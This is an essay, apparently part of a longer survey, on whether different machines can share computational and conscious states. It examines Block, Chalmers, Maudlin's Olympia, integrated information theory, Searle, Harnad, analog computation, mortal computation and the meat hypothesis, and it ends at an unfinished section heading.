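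Block guessed that a billion people might be enough to carry out the machine table, but the table would need at least one line for each state, and even the Manchester computer that Turing described had far more than a billion states. The population would also have only one undivided state at a time, so it need not share the brain's causal topology. Chalmers's principle would apply more clearly if people played the parts of neurons. A brain has about 10^11 neurons, so each of the billion people would have to play about a hundred.

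Chalmers answers doubts about such systems by saying that it is just as surprising that 10^11 neurons can produce experience. Block had already replied that we know brains can do it because we have both brains and experiences, but we have no similar knowledge about a population with radios. Chalmers considers this exchange a stand-off, so he turned to the replacement arguments.

Chalmers extends those arguments to Searle's Chinese room. First, demons replace the neurons. Then one demon takes over the work of two neighbours, and this continues until a single demon does everything. Chalmers thinks the whole system would keep the original experiences, which would not be the demon's own. He doesn't discuss speed, but each time a demon takes on another's work, it has to work faster or the system will slow down. Suppose the last demon needs a second to update one neuron, and every neuron needs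 an update for each millisecond of brain time. With 10^11 neurons, each millisecond would then take 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years.

### A pause of a thousand years

Campero and colleagues quote two puzzles from a draft by Derek Shiller, one of their co-authors. In the first, we pause a computation for 1,000 years in the middle of an experience. In the second, the computer's clock ticks only once every 1,000 years, and the machine is idle between steps.

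Suppose a person runs on a machine, and a one-second pain normally takes 1,000 steps of a millisecond each. In one case, the machine stops after step 500 and carries out step 501 a thousand years later. In another, the 1,000 steps take a million years. If nothing in the machine's inputs reveals the date, its states follow one another as usual in both cases, and the person will say afterwards that the pain lasted a second. We can't learn from this what, if anything, she felt between steps.

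There are at least three possible answers, which have different consequences for the timing caveat.

| Answer | The 1,000-year pause | One tick per millennium | Timing caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt time follows the order of steps | The pain feels like one second without a gap | The pain feels like one second | Holds for how experience feels |
| Experience needs physical durations within limits | The pain stops, or at least isn't the same | There is no pain, or a different one | Holds for experience only within the limits |
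| The question has no determinate answer | No fact settles whether the pain continues | No fact settles how long the pain lasts | Holds for computation, but has no definite application to the length of an experience |

Mogensen discusses a case that makes the first answer attractive. Tiny probes record every detail of the activity in Simone's nervous system from birth to death, and a computer later simulates it at different clock speeds. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades. If what the brain is made of doesn't matter, Simone has the same experiences in each run.

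Mogensen rejects the argument that a slower run would make Simone's life no better or worse because the computation is the same. A theory based on Turing machines leaves out duration, but that isn't evidence that duration doesn't matter. For the same reason, we can't infer from the timing caveat that felt time follows the order of steps. The caveat is about how to classify computations, and we would need a separate argument to apply it to experience.

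The first answer also leaves open what happens between steps. Some evidence suggests that ordinary experience updates at intervals. Mogensen describes an experiment in which people watched a stream of vertical lines with small shifts to one side or the other. Two opposite shifts cancelled out if they were less than 450 milliseconds apart. But when shifts came at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, although the last two were closer together. This suggests that vision processes information in separate windows.

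Consciousness could continue between such updates. Mogensen suggests that a mind might hold each experience until the next update, as a liquid crystal display holds an image. If Shiller's slow computer worked like this, an unchanging moment of pain would last 1,000 years. If consciousness instead came in brief flashes, centuries would pass between them without any experience. According to the first answer, the person couldn't feel the difference.

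The second answer could follow from a controversial principle that Mogensen mentions, on which an experience must have any temporal property it represents. An experience of a one-second tone would then have to last one second. Suppose we slow someone's brain and surroundings a thousandfold and play her the tone. Her experience would last 1,000 seconds and would represent a tone of that length, but she would sincerely say that the tone had lasted one second, and she would be as wrong about her experience as Joe is about his.

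Rhythms in the brain don't clearly support the second answer either, even if consciousness requires distant groups of neurons to work in synchrony. Neurons that fire together will still do so if everything slows down equally. A limit in milliseconds would have to come from something that depends on physical rates. For example, some theories connect consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field. If the same charges moved a thousand times more slowly, the currents and their magnetic fields would be a thousand times weaker. On such a theory, experience would have to fade or suddenly vanish as the brain slowed, while the person went on describing it as vivid. Chalmers raised the same dilemma about replacing neurons.

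The length of a paused experience may be indeterminate, like the length of a chess game adjourned overnight. If the players play for two hours in the evening and two in the morning, we can say that the game lasted four hours or that it lasted all night, and once we know when each move took place, there is nothing more to discover. Mogensen points out that to compare two experiences moment by moment, we have to pair their moments by either clock time or felt time, and each choice seems to assume the answer. He doesn't conclude that there is no answer, and he thinks clock time may well be what matters.

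Pauses are also common in ordinary computers, which often interrupt one program to run another. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, notes that clusters of graphics processors interweave the computations for many chat responses. If each computation would be conscious when run alone, the cluster might contain many minds or at most one. Shiller finds both views coherent and sees no clear way to choose between them, but there may still be a fact about which is right. The idea that there is no such fact is also much harder to accept for pain than for chess, because it seems to matter enormously whether someone suffered for one second or a thousand years.

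A functionalist could instead set timing aside when identifying the kind of experience, but not when measuring its amount. On this view, if a PC and a Mac ran the same pain-producing program at different speeds, they could be in the same kind of pain, but the slower machine would be in pain for longer.

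## Can two systems do the same computation and still differ in the causes that matter to consciousness?

A functionalist who says that the slower machine would be in pain for longer still assumes that running the right program is enough for pain. This is an instance of what Chalmers calls computational sufficiency, the claim that the right kind of computational structure is enough for a mind. Two objections to this claim are compatible with different machines performing the same computation. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that computation depends partly on what would have happened with other inputs, whereas experience depends only on what does happen. Supporters of integrated information theory argue that experience depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, which a program doesn't specify. Campero and colleagues class both as objections to the letter and the spirit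 of computational functionalism.

### A machine that repeats one run

In *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), Maudlin looks for the least active machine that could be conscious. He starts with a Turing machine called Klara and supposes that Klara has a toothache whenever it runs a certain program on a certain tape. The tape is a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. Klara's material doesn't matter, and Maudlin imagines clockwork that might have to be as big as the solar system.

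A simple program shows how the construction works, although nobody would expect it to cause a toothache. Suppose Klara counts the full troughs it meets, like the odd-even automaton. It leaves each trough full if the count is now odd, and empty if the count is even. If three troughs start out full, empty and full, the run goes like this:

| Trough | Klara's state on arrival | Water on arrival | What Klara does |
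|---|---|---|---|
| First | Even | full | leaves it full, goes into Odd |
| Second | Odd | empty | fills it, stays in Odd |
| Third | Odd | full | empties it, goes into Even |

Maudlin then designs a second machine, Olympia, to do the same job with as little activity as possible. An arm moves along the row of troughs, leaving the first alone, filling the second from a hose, and emptying the third by hitting a rod that opens the drain. A longer program might return to the same trough several times, so Maudlin puts an extra trough further along the row and connects it to the original with a pipe. The arm then only has to move forward.

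The arm makes the same changes to the water as Klara, but it isn't following the program. If all three troughs had been full, Klara would have left them full, empty and full, while the arm would have left them full, full and empty.

So Maudlin adds machinery for other tapes. Each trough has a float, which a latch holds at the level the water should have when the arm arrives. The arm releases the latch as it passes. The float then moves only if the water is at a different level, and its movement pulls a chain that removes a wooden block from the gears of a copy of Klara. Each trough has its own copy, stuck in the state Klara would be in on reaching that trough. One further copy takes over when the arm reaches the end, so our three troughs need four copies. Starting any copy stops the arm.

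If all three troughs are full, the float at the second trough rises and starts a copy of Klara in state Odd. This copy empties the second trough and leaves the third full, as the original Klara would have. Olympia now gives the right result for every tape. It also goes through the right states, if we count it as being in Odd whenever either the arm is at the second or third trough or a copy of Klara is running and is in Odd. Many of a PC's states are disjunctions too, so this one is less contrived than it looks.

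### Why the idle parts matter

When Olympia runs on the original tape, only the arm, the latches and some water move. The chains hang slack and none of the copies starts. Maudlin argues that a computational theory of consciousness is committed to the first two of these claims, and that they conflict with the third:

1. Any system that runs the program on this tape has a toothache while it does so.
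2. A system can have a toothache only if it is performing a nontrivial computation.
3. Whether a system has a toothache during some period depends only on its physical activity in that period.

Olympia is running the program, so it has a toothache by claim 1. The copies of Klara are inactive, so by claim 3 we could take them away and the arm would still have the toothache. But without the copies, the arm makes the same movements whatever the troughs contain. It isn't performing a nontrivial computation, so by claim 2 it can't have a toothache.

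Removing the clockwork may seem like a large physical change, so Maudlin offers two smaller ones. In one, a thin piece of metal hangs between the gear teeth of each copy without touching anything. If a float released one of the copies, its gears would jam. In the other, the chains slowly rust until they would snap if anything pulled them. Either way, Olympia no longer follows the program on other tapes. The toothache should therefore vanish when the metal is added or the chains become too weak, even though nothing in the run has changed.

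Maudlin compares this to a pinball machine. Taking out pins that a ball never goes near changes where other balls would have gone, but that ball still rolls down by exactly the same process.

He applies the same reasoning to brains. Suppose recordings show that every neuron fired in exactly the same pattern during two periods, but between them someone cut a connection that played no part in the activity in either. The cut changes what the brain would have done in other circumstances, so a computationalist has to allow that the person might have been conscious during the first period and not the second.

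Maudlin's argument against computationalism doesn't depend on Olympia's odd materials or its speed. He considers a computer that is as slow as Shiller's and spends 999 of every 1,000 years in pieces. He finds it strange that such a machine might have experiences, but sees no way to turn that strangeness into an objection. Someone could therefore accept his argument without objecting to the timing caveat.

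A computationalist can't easily escape Maudlin's argument by dropping the requirement about other inputs, because that requirement stops Putnam's rock from implementing every program. Klein (2019), in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, notes that Maudlin assumes such requirements are enough to avoid Putnam's conclusion. Maudlin starts from this standard answer to Putnam and finds a new problem in it.

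### Is Olympia doing the same thing as Klara?

*The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) offers the most direct reply. It argues that the input to a computation has to be an active cause of what the machine does, and that Olympia fails this test. When Klara reaches a full trough, the water holds up the float and so affects which way the gears turn. Olympia's arm leaves the first trough alone because of the way somebody built it, and the water's only role is that it doesn't interrupt the arm.

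Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, objects that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and an actual computation. An algorithm covers every possible tape, while an actual computation deals with only one. We could use this distinction to say that a machine implements a program for some inputs and not others. Then, if a piece of metal would stop Klara's gears only on a different tape, Klara could still have its toothache on this one.

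These two replies work well together, but they relax Chalmers's condition for implementation, which excluded the faulty push-button because of what it would have done on a second press, even though that press never came. If a machine may break some of its program's rules, we need to know how many it can break before it is merely replaying a run. Requiring the input to be an active cause might settle this, but only if we can explain active causes without relying on what would have happened with a different input.

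In *Olympia and Other O-Machines*, Colin Klein, who wrote about the Atari with Ritchie, accepts that Olympia computes but denies that it has the architecture of an ordinary Turing machine. He classes it with Turing's O-machines, which can consult an "oracle" that supplies an answer in one basic step. For Klein, a machine's basic operations are the most basic points at which we can intervene in what it does. If we nudged Klara's gears from Odd to Even between the first and second troughs, Klara would treat the remaining troughs differently. We couldn't change the arm's state alone in this way, because pushing it to another trough changes both its state and its place on the tape.

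This fits Pylyshyn's idea that two systems share an algorithm in the strong sense only if they share their basic operations. It lets a computationalist say that Klara's architecture matters and that Olympia lacks it. But it doesn't help much with the cut connection in the brain, where the architecture stays almost the same and only the effects of some possible interventions change.

The computationalist could instead reject claim 3 and say that experience depends partly on a system's dispositions. Maudlin grants that intelligence and understanding seem more like dispositions than a toothache does. But even for intelligence, he thinks it odd that moving the blocks a few centimetres could turn an intelligent solution into a stupid one when the machine produces both in the same way. The view is harder to accept for experience, because neuroscientists who found identical firing would normally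 infer identical experience. Maudlin admits that such intuitions can be given up, but points out that computationalists rely on similar ones when they imagine replacing neurons with chips.

Maudlin's conclusion is compatible with functionalism. A functionalist cares about the causes that produce behaviour, and Olympia's idle copies cause nothing while the arm is moving. Maudlin has no objection to a conscious brain made of silicon, or even of water pipes, if its parts really influence one another in the same pattern as neurons do.

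Chalmers's causal topology comes close to this. Olympia doesn't share Klara's topology, because the position of one arm represents the state of all Klara's gears at once. But someone could presumably replace each part of Klara with a small arm that replays the part's movements, and add a stopped copy of the part to take over if its neighbours do something unexpected. The rules for each part would still hold, but most of the actual influence between the parts would be gone. If that is possible, a definition of causal topology in terms of rules leaves out something that Maudlin thinks matters.

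### How integrated information works

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) also makes consciousness depend on physical causes, but in a different way. Tononi starts from features of experience, such as its unity, and tries to work out what a physical system would need to have them. The theory's central quantity is Φ (phi), which *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* describes as a measure of how far the whole system influences its parts while they keep distinct functions.

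In a toy example, two units, A and B, are each either on or off. Every millisecond, each unit takes on the other's value. If A is on and B is off, then a millisecond later A will be off and B will be on, so the present state determines which of the four possible states comes next. If we cut the wire from A to B and let a coin toss decide what B receives, we can still predict A, but B could be on or off, which leaves two possible next states. Cutting the other wire instead also leaves two, so we can't divide the pair without losing information about its next state.

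Suppose instead that B copies A, but A gets its values from outside the pair. We can divide the pair by cutting any connections from B to A. There are none, so the cut changes nothing. The theory scores a system by the division that changes it least, so this pair scores zero.

The same goes for any feed-forward system, in which signals never return to a unit they have left. We can put the earlier units on one side and the later ones on the other, and "cut" a return path that doesn't exist. (The theory's real measure is more complicated, and also considers what the present state reveals about the past.)

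A feed-forward system can nevertheless produce the same outputs as one with a loop for a limited number of steps. The odd-even circuit feeds its stored voltage back into an exclusive-or gate. For three steps, an engineer could instead use a chain of three such gates, each of which combines the next input with the previous gate's result. The chain gives the same output at each step. It also goes through the same states, if Odd corresponds to a high voltage at whichever gate is in use. But the chain must score zero, whereas a system with a loop can score more. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch give a similar pair, in which the feed-forward version needs more components.

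The score also depends on how we divide time. If we look at A and B in steps of a microsecond, each unit almost always keeps its own value, and cutting the wires makes almost no difference. In steps of two milliseconds, each value moves to the other unit and back, so each unit again seems to keep its own. Of these three step lengths, one millisecond gives the highest score.

IIT handles such cases with its exclusion postulate, which Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, describe as selecting the single grain at which a system's cause-effect structure is greatest. The grain includes both the size of the units and the length of the time steps. IIT applies this rule to physical parts rather than a programmer's variables because it holds that an experience exists for the system itself, regardless of how anyone outside uses the system.

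So physical time matters in IIT, but a uniform slowdown need not affect consciousness. If A and B exchanged values once a second, the best step would be a second long and the score would be the same.

### A computer that simulates another system

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, including Tononi and Koch, apply integrated information theory (IIT) to pairs of systems made of simple on-off units. In each pair, one system is a basic stored-program computer that simulates the other fully enough to be functionally equivalent to it. According to IIT, the two still don't have the same experience, whatever function the simulated system performs. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could reproduce human behaviour, possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brains, without reproducing our experience.

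This is a deduction from the theory, so it can't be evidence that the theory is true. We can see roughly why IIT has this consequence by imagining a computer that simulates A and B. The computer keeps their values in two places in memory. To update them, the processor copies A's value into a register, writes B's value in A's place, and then writes the register's value in B's place. No wire runs directly between the two places, so they affect each other only through the processor, which also does the same kind of work for everything else in memory.

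Signals can still travel from one place to the other and back, so the computer isn't purely feed-forward. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that under IIT a physical computer would probably break up into many parts without meaningful causal structure, whatever software it runs. Under the same theory, a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious.

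If IIT is true, a PC and a Mac can still share computational states, but we can infer little about consciousness from that, because their circuits might divide into different parts even while they run the same program. A PC that switched from playing chess to simulating a brain would probably also divide in much the same way as before, since its circuits would be the same.

A critic of computationalism can't simply add this argument to Maudlin's, because IIT conflicts with his claim 3. IIT's score depends on what the units would do if they were in other states, so a piece of metal that touched nothing could change the score if it would have stopped a unit from responding. Anyone convinced by Maudlin's example of the cut connection also has a reason to doubt IIT.

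The best-known objection to IIT, the "unfolding argument", uses pairs like the loop and the chain of gates. The two systems behave identically, so no test of their behaviour, including any reports of their experiences, could confirm that one is conscious and the other isn't. Critics conclude that the theory is either false or untestable. The objection may also count against functionalists who hold that the method matters as well as the behaviour, since they too believe that two systems could behave alike and differ mentally. Supporters of IIT can reply that we should test the theory on people, whose reports we have reason to trust, and then apply it to other systems.

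Scientists disagree sharply about the theory, including about whether it is scientific. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) cites both *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* and *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, a paper by Tononi and others. But the theory isn't confined to the fringes. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) cites a 2026 *Nature* article on why AI is not conscious, which Tononi wrote with Block and the neuroscientist Anil Seth.

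### Which causes belong to the system?

In the simulation of A and B, changing the stored value of A between updates changes the stored value of B after the next one. This is a real physical effect inside the computer, so a supporter of Chalmers could reasonably ask why it should count for nothing just because it passes through a processor.

The two papers that set out intrinsic computational functionalism try to say when such effects belong to the system itself. Ma and Kanai accept that consciousness can't depend on labels that observers choose, but deny that all computation depends on them. They propose two criteria for any computational property that might matter to consciousness:

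- The system must have the property whatever anyone calls its states. A heart generates pressure regardless of whether we call it a pump, but nothing in a coin determines which side is heads.
- The property must belong to an organisation in which the system's variables constrain one another, and this must show in how the system responds when something disturbs it.

Ma and Kanai treat these as necessary conditions, so a system could meet both without being conscious. They also separate three kinds of choice in describing a computation. Someone can choose labels, such as which voltage to call 1. A scientist can choose which variables and boundaries to study, though experiments constrain that choice. Finally, the system's own dynamics may favour a particular grain. Ma and Kanai think arguments like Searle's succeed only against theories that make consciousness depend on labels.

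Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, apply the idea to simulated brains. They start with a definition from their earlier work. Let δ*(x, w) be the state a system reaches if it starts in state x and receives the sequence of inputs w, and let o be the output in a given state. Then two states x and y are equivalent if

o(δ*(x, w)) = o(δ*(y, w)) for every possible sequence w.

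Two states are equivalent if no series of inputs could ever reveal a difference between them. Suppose the four-notch wheel that counts pulses from 0 to 3 raises a flag at 1 and 3. Notches 0 and 2 are then equivalent, and so are 1 and 3. We can merge the equivalent states to get the odd-even automaton without deciding what any state means.

But this definition discards too much. It treats the wheel and a push-button as having the same structure, and Kanai and Ma acknowledge that it can't distinguish a system with loops from its feed-forward equivalent, or from a lookup table with the same behaviour. They replace it with a richer definition that includes how changes to internal parts would affect other internal parts as well as the output. Their main result is that if consciousness depends on this richer organisation, then any system that physically has the same organisation has the same consciousness-relevant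 properties, even if we call it a simulation. Anyone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious must then say which part of the organisation it lacks.

Supporters of IIT can meet that demand by pointing to the causal structure of the circuits. Functionalists might answer that treating circuits as the units is also an outside choice, like calling 5 volts "1", but the two criteria don't support this. In the simulation, changing the stored value of A between updates affects B just as it does in the original pair. Changing the register halfway through an update also affects the result, but nothing in the original corresponds to the register. So the simulation matches the original only if we leave out changes to the register. The descriptions with and without those changes are both independent of labels, and experiments would confirm both.

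Kanai and Ma leave it to a theory of consciousness to determine which changes are admissible. Ma and Kanai do suggest ways for the dynamics to select a grain, but one of their two examples, IIT's exclusion postulate, itself comes from a theory of consciousness. The other is effective information, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's measure of how well a system's transitions distinguish one next state from another under intervention. Such measures might select different grains for the same computer. Their second criterion also concerns what a system would do if disturbed, so their view conflicts with Maudlin's claim 3, as IIT does.

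Functionalists would therefore do better to challenge the exclusion postulate than the choice of hardware. The gates affect one another, and so do the stored values of A and B. IIT is compatible with the stored values having effects, but its exclusion postulate implies that they can't support an experience of their own when the circuits that store them have more integrated causal structure at another grain. Functionalists need a reason to think that more than one grain can support experience, or that the only one that does is the level of the program.

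## Does it matter to a mind what its machinery is made of?

According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how a machine's parts affect one another, but not on what they are made of. Other critics of computational functionalism think the material matters too. Some of them doubt that computational states are independent of hardware. Others accept that they are, so they don't dispute the claim about the PC and the Mac. They deny only that mental states are computational.

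Campero and colleagues sort fourteen objections to consciousness in digital machines by Marr's three levels and by how strong they are. The weakest count against computational functionalism but leave open whether a digital machine could be conscious. Stronger ones imply that the right organisation would be very hard to achieve in a digital machine, and the strongest imply that no digital machine could be conscious. A computational functionalist who thinks the mind is an analog computation can therefore deny that any digital machine could be conscious. It is also possible to reject computational functionalism but expect a digital machine to be conscious if its hardware had some further feature.

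This taxonomy doesn't directly address whether computational states are independent of hardware. If we ask that of the objections about material, we get roughly these answers.

| What the material contributes, according to the critic | Are computational states independent of hardware? | Are mental states computational? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal powers that no program has | Yes | No |
| Physical quantities that represent other quantities | Only in digital computers | Perhaps, but the computation is analog |
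| Chemistry and metabolism that the brain's functions rely on | In computers, but perhaps not in brains | Doubtful |
| Low energy use | In computers, at a price | Perhaps, but the computation is tied to the brain |
| A biological mechanism, needed as well as the right computation | Yes | Not entirely |

### A furnace that heats nothing

Searle held that minds depend on the specific causal powers of brain tissue. He compared thinking to digestion, which needs real acids and enzymes. A computer that simulates the chemistry of a stomach doesn't digest anything. He also gave a more formal argument, which Chalmers sets out in four steps:

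1. A computer program is purely syntactic, a matter of symbols and rules.
2. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics, or meaning.
3. Minds have semantics.
4. So implementing a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

Chalmers replies that step 1 is about programs, whereas step 4 is about the machines that run them. A program is an abstract object, but in a running computer voltages causally affect one another, much as neurons do. The fact that a musical score makes no sound doesn't mean that a performance of it is silent. This seems a good answer to the argument as stated, but it doesn't explain how a running machine could come to mean anything. Chalmers acknowledges that this is a substantial question, as it is for brains.

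Searle's argument takes it for granted that very different machines can run the same program. That is partly why he thinks a program can't supply whatever brain tissue supplies. (His argument about the wall is a separate attack on the idea that there are objective facts about computation.)

Chalmers holds that a simulation reproduces any property that depends only on causal organisation, and that most mental properties are of this kind. Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, objects that this confuses two ways of having a causal structure. A computer can mirror a furnace formally, because we can interpret its symbols as temperatures and amounts of fuel, but it doesn't physically have the furnace's causal structure, so it can't heat a house. The computer has its own causal structure, but Harnad considers it the wrong one.

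Harnad contrasts a synthetic heart, which pumps blood, with a simulated heart, which pumps nothing. The synthetic heart shows that his objection doesn't depend on biological tissue. His own view, "dynamism", is that some physical dynamics are essential to thinking, and a device without neurons might have them. He doesn't rely on what he calls "neuralism", the view that the brain's chemistry is essential.

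According to Harnad, nobody mistakes a simulated solar system for a real one because anyone can see that nothing in the computer is orbiting. But only the thinker can observe thinking, so we can't check whether a simulated thinker lacks it. He thinks the dancing qualia argument relies on this. If feeling is like heat, switching from neurons to chips could remove it, and the person would be unable to report the loss only because Chalmers stipulated that the inputs and outputs stay the same. That is a fair objection to treating the person's silence as proof that the feeling remains. But Chalmers also assumes that people can potentially notice changes in their own experience. Harnad has to reject that premise, which oddly implies that someone's feelings could vanish while everything they thought and said about them stayed the same.

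Some simulations do reproduce what they simulate. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) point out that a simulated calculator really adds and digital money is real money, although nobody can eat a simulated tikka masala. They conclude that Searle's comparison doesn't settle whether a simulated mind is a mind, because we would already have to know whether minds are more like calculators or more like food. The same objection applies to Harnad's furnace. Because thought is private, we could be wrong about a simulated mind, but that doesn't show that we are wrong.

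### Numbers as voltages

When a PC's running total goes from 7 to 8, its last four binary digits change from 0111 to 1000. If a high voltage stands for 1, the total goes up while the number of high voltages drops from three to one. An analog computer might instead represent the total as 7 volts and then 8 volts.

Maley regards this as the real difference between digital and analog representation. In the PC, voltages represent digits, and the digits represent a number. In the analog computer, the size of a physical quantity represents the number directly. That quantity can vary continuously or in steps. The second hand of a clock may move in jumps, but its angle still grows with the time it represents.

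An analog computer can represent a number with a voltage or the rotation of a shaft, so the same analog computation can occur in more than one material. But a PC that solves the same equations has no single physical quantity that grows with the number it is calculating, so it emulates the analog computer without sharing its states. If mental states are analog in this sense, an analog silicon device could in principle share them with a brain, but a PC could not. Campero and colleagues therefore place this argument among the objections that, if correct, would rule out consciousness in digital computers but not in neuromorphic machines, whose hardware works more like a nervous system.

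Brains seem to use continuous quantities. In smell, for example, the exact timing of spikes may carry information that their rate does not. But we can't tell from this whether a mind has to be analog or whether a digital machine could do the same thing in a different way.

Chalmers argues that a digital approximation would be good enough. We could let the components of a combinatorial-state automaton take any real number as a value and replace its steps with differential equations, but he thinks this is unnecessary because a digital simulation can follow a continuous process as closely as we like. In a chaotic process, tiny differences grow. If a difference in the tenth decimal place doubled every hundredth of a second, it would reach the first decimal place in about a third of a second, and the simulation would then diverge from the brain. But background noise in the brain causes differences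 at least as large, so the simulation would do something the same brain might have done if its noise had been slightly different.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the mind depends on infinitely precise quantities. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that some differential equations have solutions no digital computer can calculate, but nobody has shown that a brain solves one. The reply's conclusion is weaker than the claim about the PC and the Mac, though, because two machines that each do something a brain might plausibly have done need not be in the same states at any given moment.

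Extra precision also doesn't answer Maley, because a number with a thousand digits is still represented digitally. Someone who thinks the difference between analog and digital representation matters to experience has to explain why feeling should depend on how a system represents a quantity, when a digital system could use the same quantity for all the same purposes. There is little evidence either way.

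### Gas, spikes and upkeep

Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that replacing living neurons with silicon would change how the brain works, because a neuron's activity depends on its metabolism, on electromagnetic fields and on very fine differences in timing. If the replacements differed in these respects, the person's behaviour would eventually differ too. Chalmers's thought experiment assumes that the behaviour stays the same, so it would no longer support his conclusion.

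The neuroscientist Anil Seth brings together several arguments of this kind in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. One, from Rosa Cao, concerns nitric oxide, a chemical that neurons use as a signal. It passes freely through cell membranes, so it isn't confined to the connections between neurons. A silicon replacement would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. A single cubic millimetre of brain could be divided into a billion cubes, each a thousandth of a millimetre across.

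Another argument starts from a 2023 study, which found that some spikes protect the neuron from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. A chip has no such compounds to clear, so it wouldn't need these spikes itself. But neighbouring neurons respond to them, so the chip would have to send them to keep the rest of the brain working normally. To send them at the right times, it might have to calculate the metabolic state of the neuron it replaced.

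Cao thinks evolution makes such entanglements common. New functions build on old ones, and more and more of the system comes to depend on details that may have begun as accidents. Processor designers try to prevent this so that programmers can ignore the physics.

Seth accepts that these arguments don't prove that silicon minds are impossible, since a sufficiently elaborate chip might track the nitric oxide and the missing metabolism. But he objects to simply imagining that such a chip exists, because we learn little about our world from a case that the laws of nature may forbid. His objection weakens the replacement arguments as evidence, but it would take a separate argument to show that a machine organised differently from a brain would lack experience.

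Seth also describes a test for whether a system has a level of organisation separable from its physical details. A higher-level description is informationally closed if knowing the lower-level details wouldn't help predict what happens next at the higher level. The adding program meets this condition. If the total is 12 and the next number is 8, the total will become 20, and knowing that a stored voltage is 4.7 volts rather than 4.6 doesn't help predict that. Engineers design computers to meet this condition, but brains may not work this way.

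Functionalists would have a good reason to define mental states by patterns of firing if neuroscientists could predict a brain's later firing from its earlier firing as well as they could with full information about its chemistry. If the chemistry greatly improved the predictions, a program that tracked only firing would omit something that affects firing. Functionalists could add the chemistry to their description, but they might have to keep adding details before they reached a closed level, where further detail would not improve the predictions.

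So the biological objection challenges the assumption that a brain has computational states that can be identified independently of its hardware, but it doesn't undermine that independence in a PC. Assuming such independence is plausible for a system that someone designed to separate software from hardware. For a brain, it needs evidence.

### The price of portable software

The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 2022 that thinking can't be independent of its material, because all real information processing uses energy and the amount it uses depends on the material. These premises are hard to dispute, and energy does limit which machines could exist. A brain that needed as much power as a data centre could never have evolved in an animal. But if a PC and a Mac use different amounts of energy to reach a running total of 12, that gives us no reason to deny that they are in the same computational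 state. To show that energy also affects which states machines are in, one would have to argue that a process that uses little energy performs a different computation from one that uses a lot.

The idea of "mortal computation", which Seth takes from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton among others, supports an argument of that sort. Ordinary software is "immortal" because the same program can run on new hardware after the old hardware is gone. This works only if a stored 1 stays a 1, so computers have to correct errors. Suppose each stored digit has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. If we keep three copies and go with the majority, the chance of a mistake falls to about three in a million, but we have to store and check three times as much. Real computers use more efficient methods, but these also require some extra storage and checking.

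According to this argument, brains use too little energy to keep their computations separable from their hardware. If brains compute at all, their computations must therefore be mortal, meaning that they can't be separated from the tissue that carries them out. Seth finds the argument provocative because it challenges the idea of conscious AI from within a computational view of the mind.

Adrian Thompson's experiments from the 1990s show what a mortal computation might be like. Thompson configured programmable chips using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and varies the most successful designs. Some of the designs depended on how far certain components were from the chip's power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, and Thompson tried to remove this dependence by keeping chips in fridges at different temperatures. Designs like these might fail on another, supposedly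 identical chip.

Even so, an engineer could presumably write an ordinary program to do the same task, so the result may not depend on a particular piece of hardware even if the method does. If brains perform mortal computations, a computer may be unable to share their exact states. This matters only if the mind depends on those exact states rather than on a looser organisation that many methods could produce.

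Low energy use also doesn't clearly make a system's organisation inseparable from its material. A system that tolerates errors doesn't have to spend energy preventing them all. Its organisation could still be robust enough to occur in a different material, just as two musicians can play the same tune without matching every vibration.

### Comb jellies and the meat hypothesis

Block distinguishes a functional role from its realiser, the mechanism that fills the role. In humans, certain roles and certain biological realisers both accompany consciousness, and we don't know whether consciousness depends on the roles, the realisers or both. Computers with sophisticated programs are better candidates for consciousness than simple animals if it depends on the roles, but worse candidates if it depends on the realisers.

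The "meat hypothesis", as Block calls it, is that the right computation isn't enough for consciousness, because the realisers matter too. As Chandaria and colleagues explain, this doesn't tie consciousness to particular chemicals. Our neurons use sodium, potassium and calcium ions, but Block allows that others might do. His best candidate for the essential mechanism is electrochemical signalling, in which electrical pulses travel along a neuron and chemicals carry signals across the gaps to other cells. One reason this might be special, Godfrey-Smith suggests, is that large-scale waves of ions in the fluid around neurons help to coordinate brain activity and may contribute to the unity of experience.

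Block's evidence comes from evolution. Comb jellies, which look a little like jellyfish, may belong to the earliest branch of the animal family tree. During at least one stage of their lives, their nervous system seems to be electrical except for chemical connections where it meets the outside world. Octopuses, crows and people evolved from animals with electrochemical nervous systems, while no strong candidates for consciousness evolved from animals with purely electrical ones.

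This comparison is suggestive but rather weak, because it covers very few evolutionary lineages, and they differ in many ways besides their signalling. Electrochemical signalling might have led to complex minds because it was a good way to carry out complex computations, not because it adds something that computation lacks. To separate the effects of the computation from those of the mechanism, we would need two creatures that performed the same computations by different mechanisms, and comb jellies don't perform the same computations as crows. Even with such a pair, we couldn't use behaviour to decide which of them was conscious, since they would behave the same way.

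The meat hypothesis is compatible with identifying computational states independently of hardware. Block could accept that a computer and a brain are in the same computational state and still say that only the brain is in pain.

### Do different bodies ever share a mental state?

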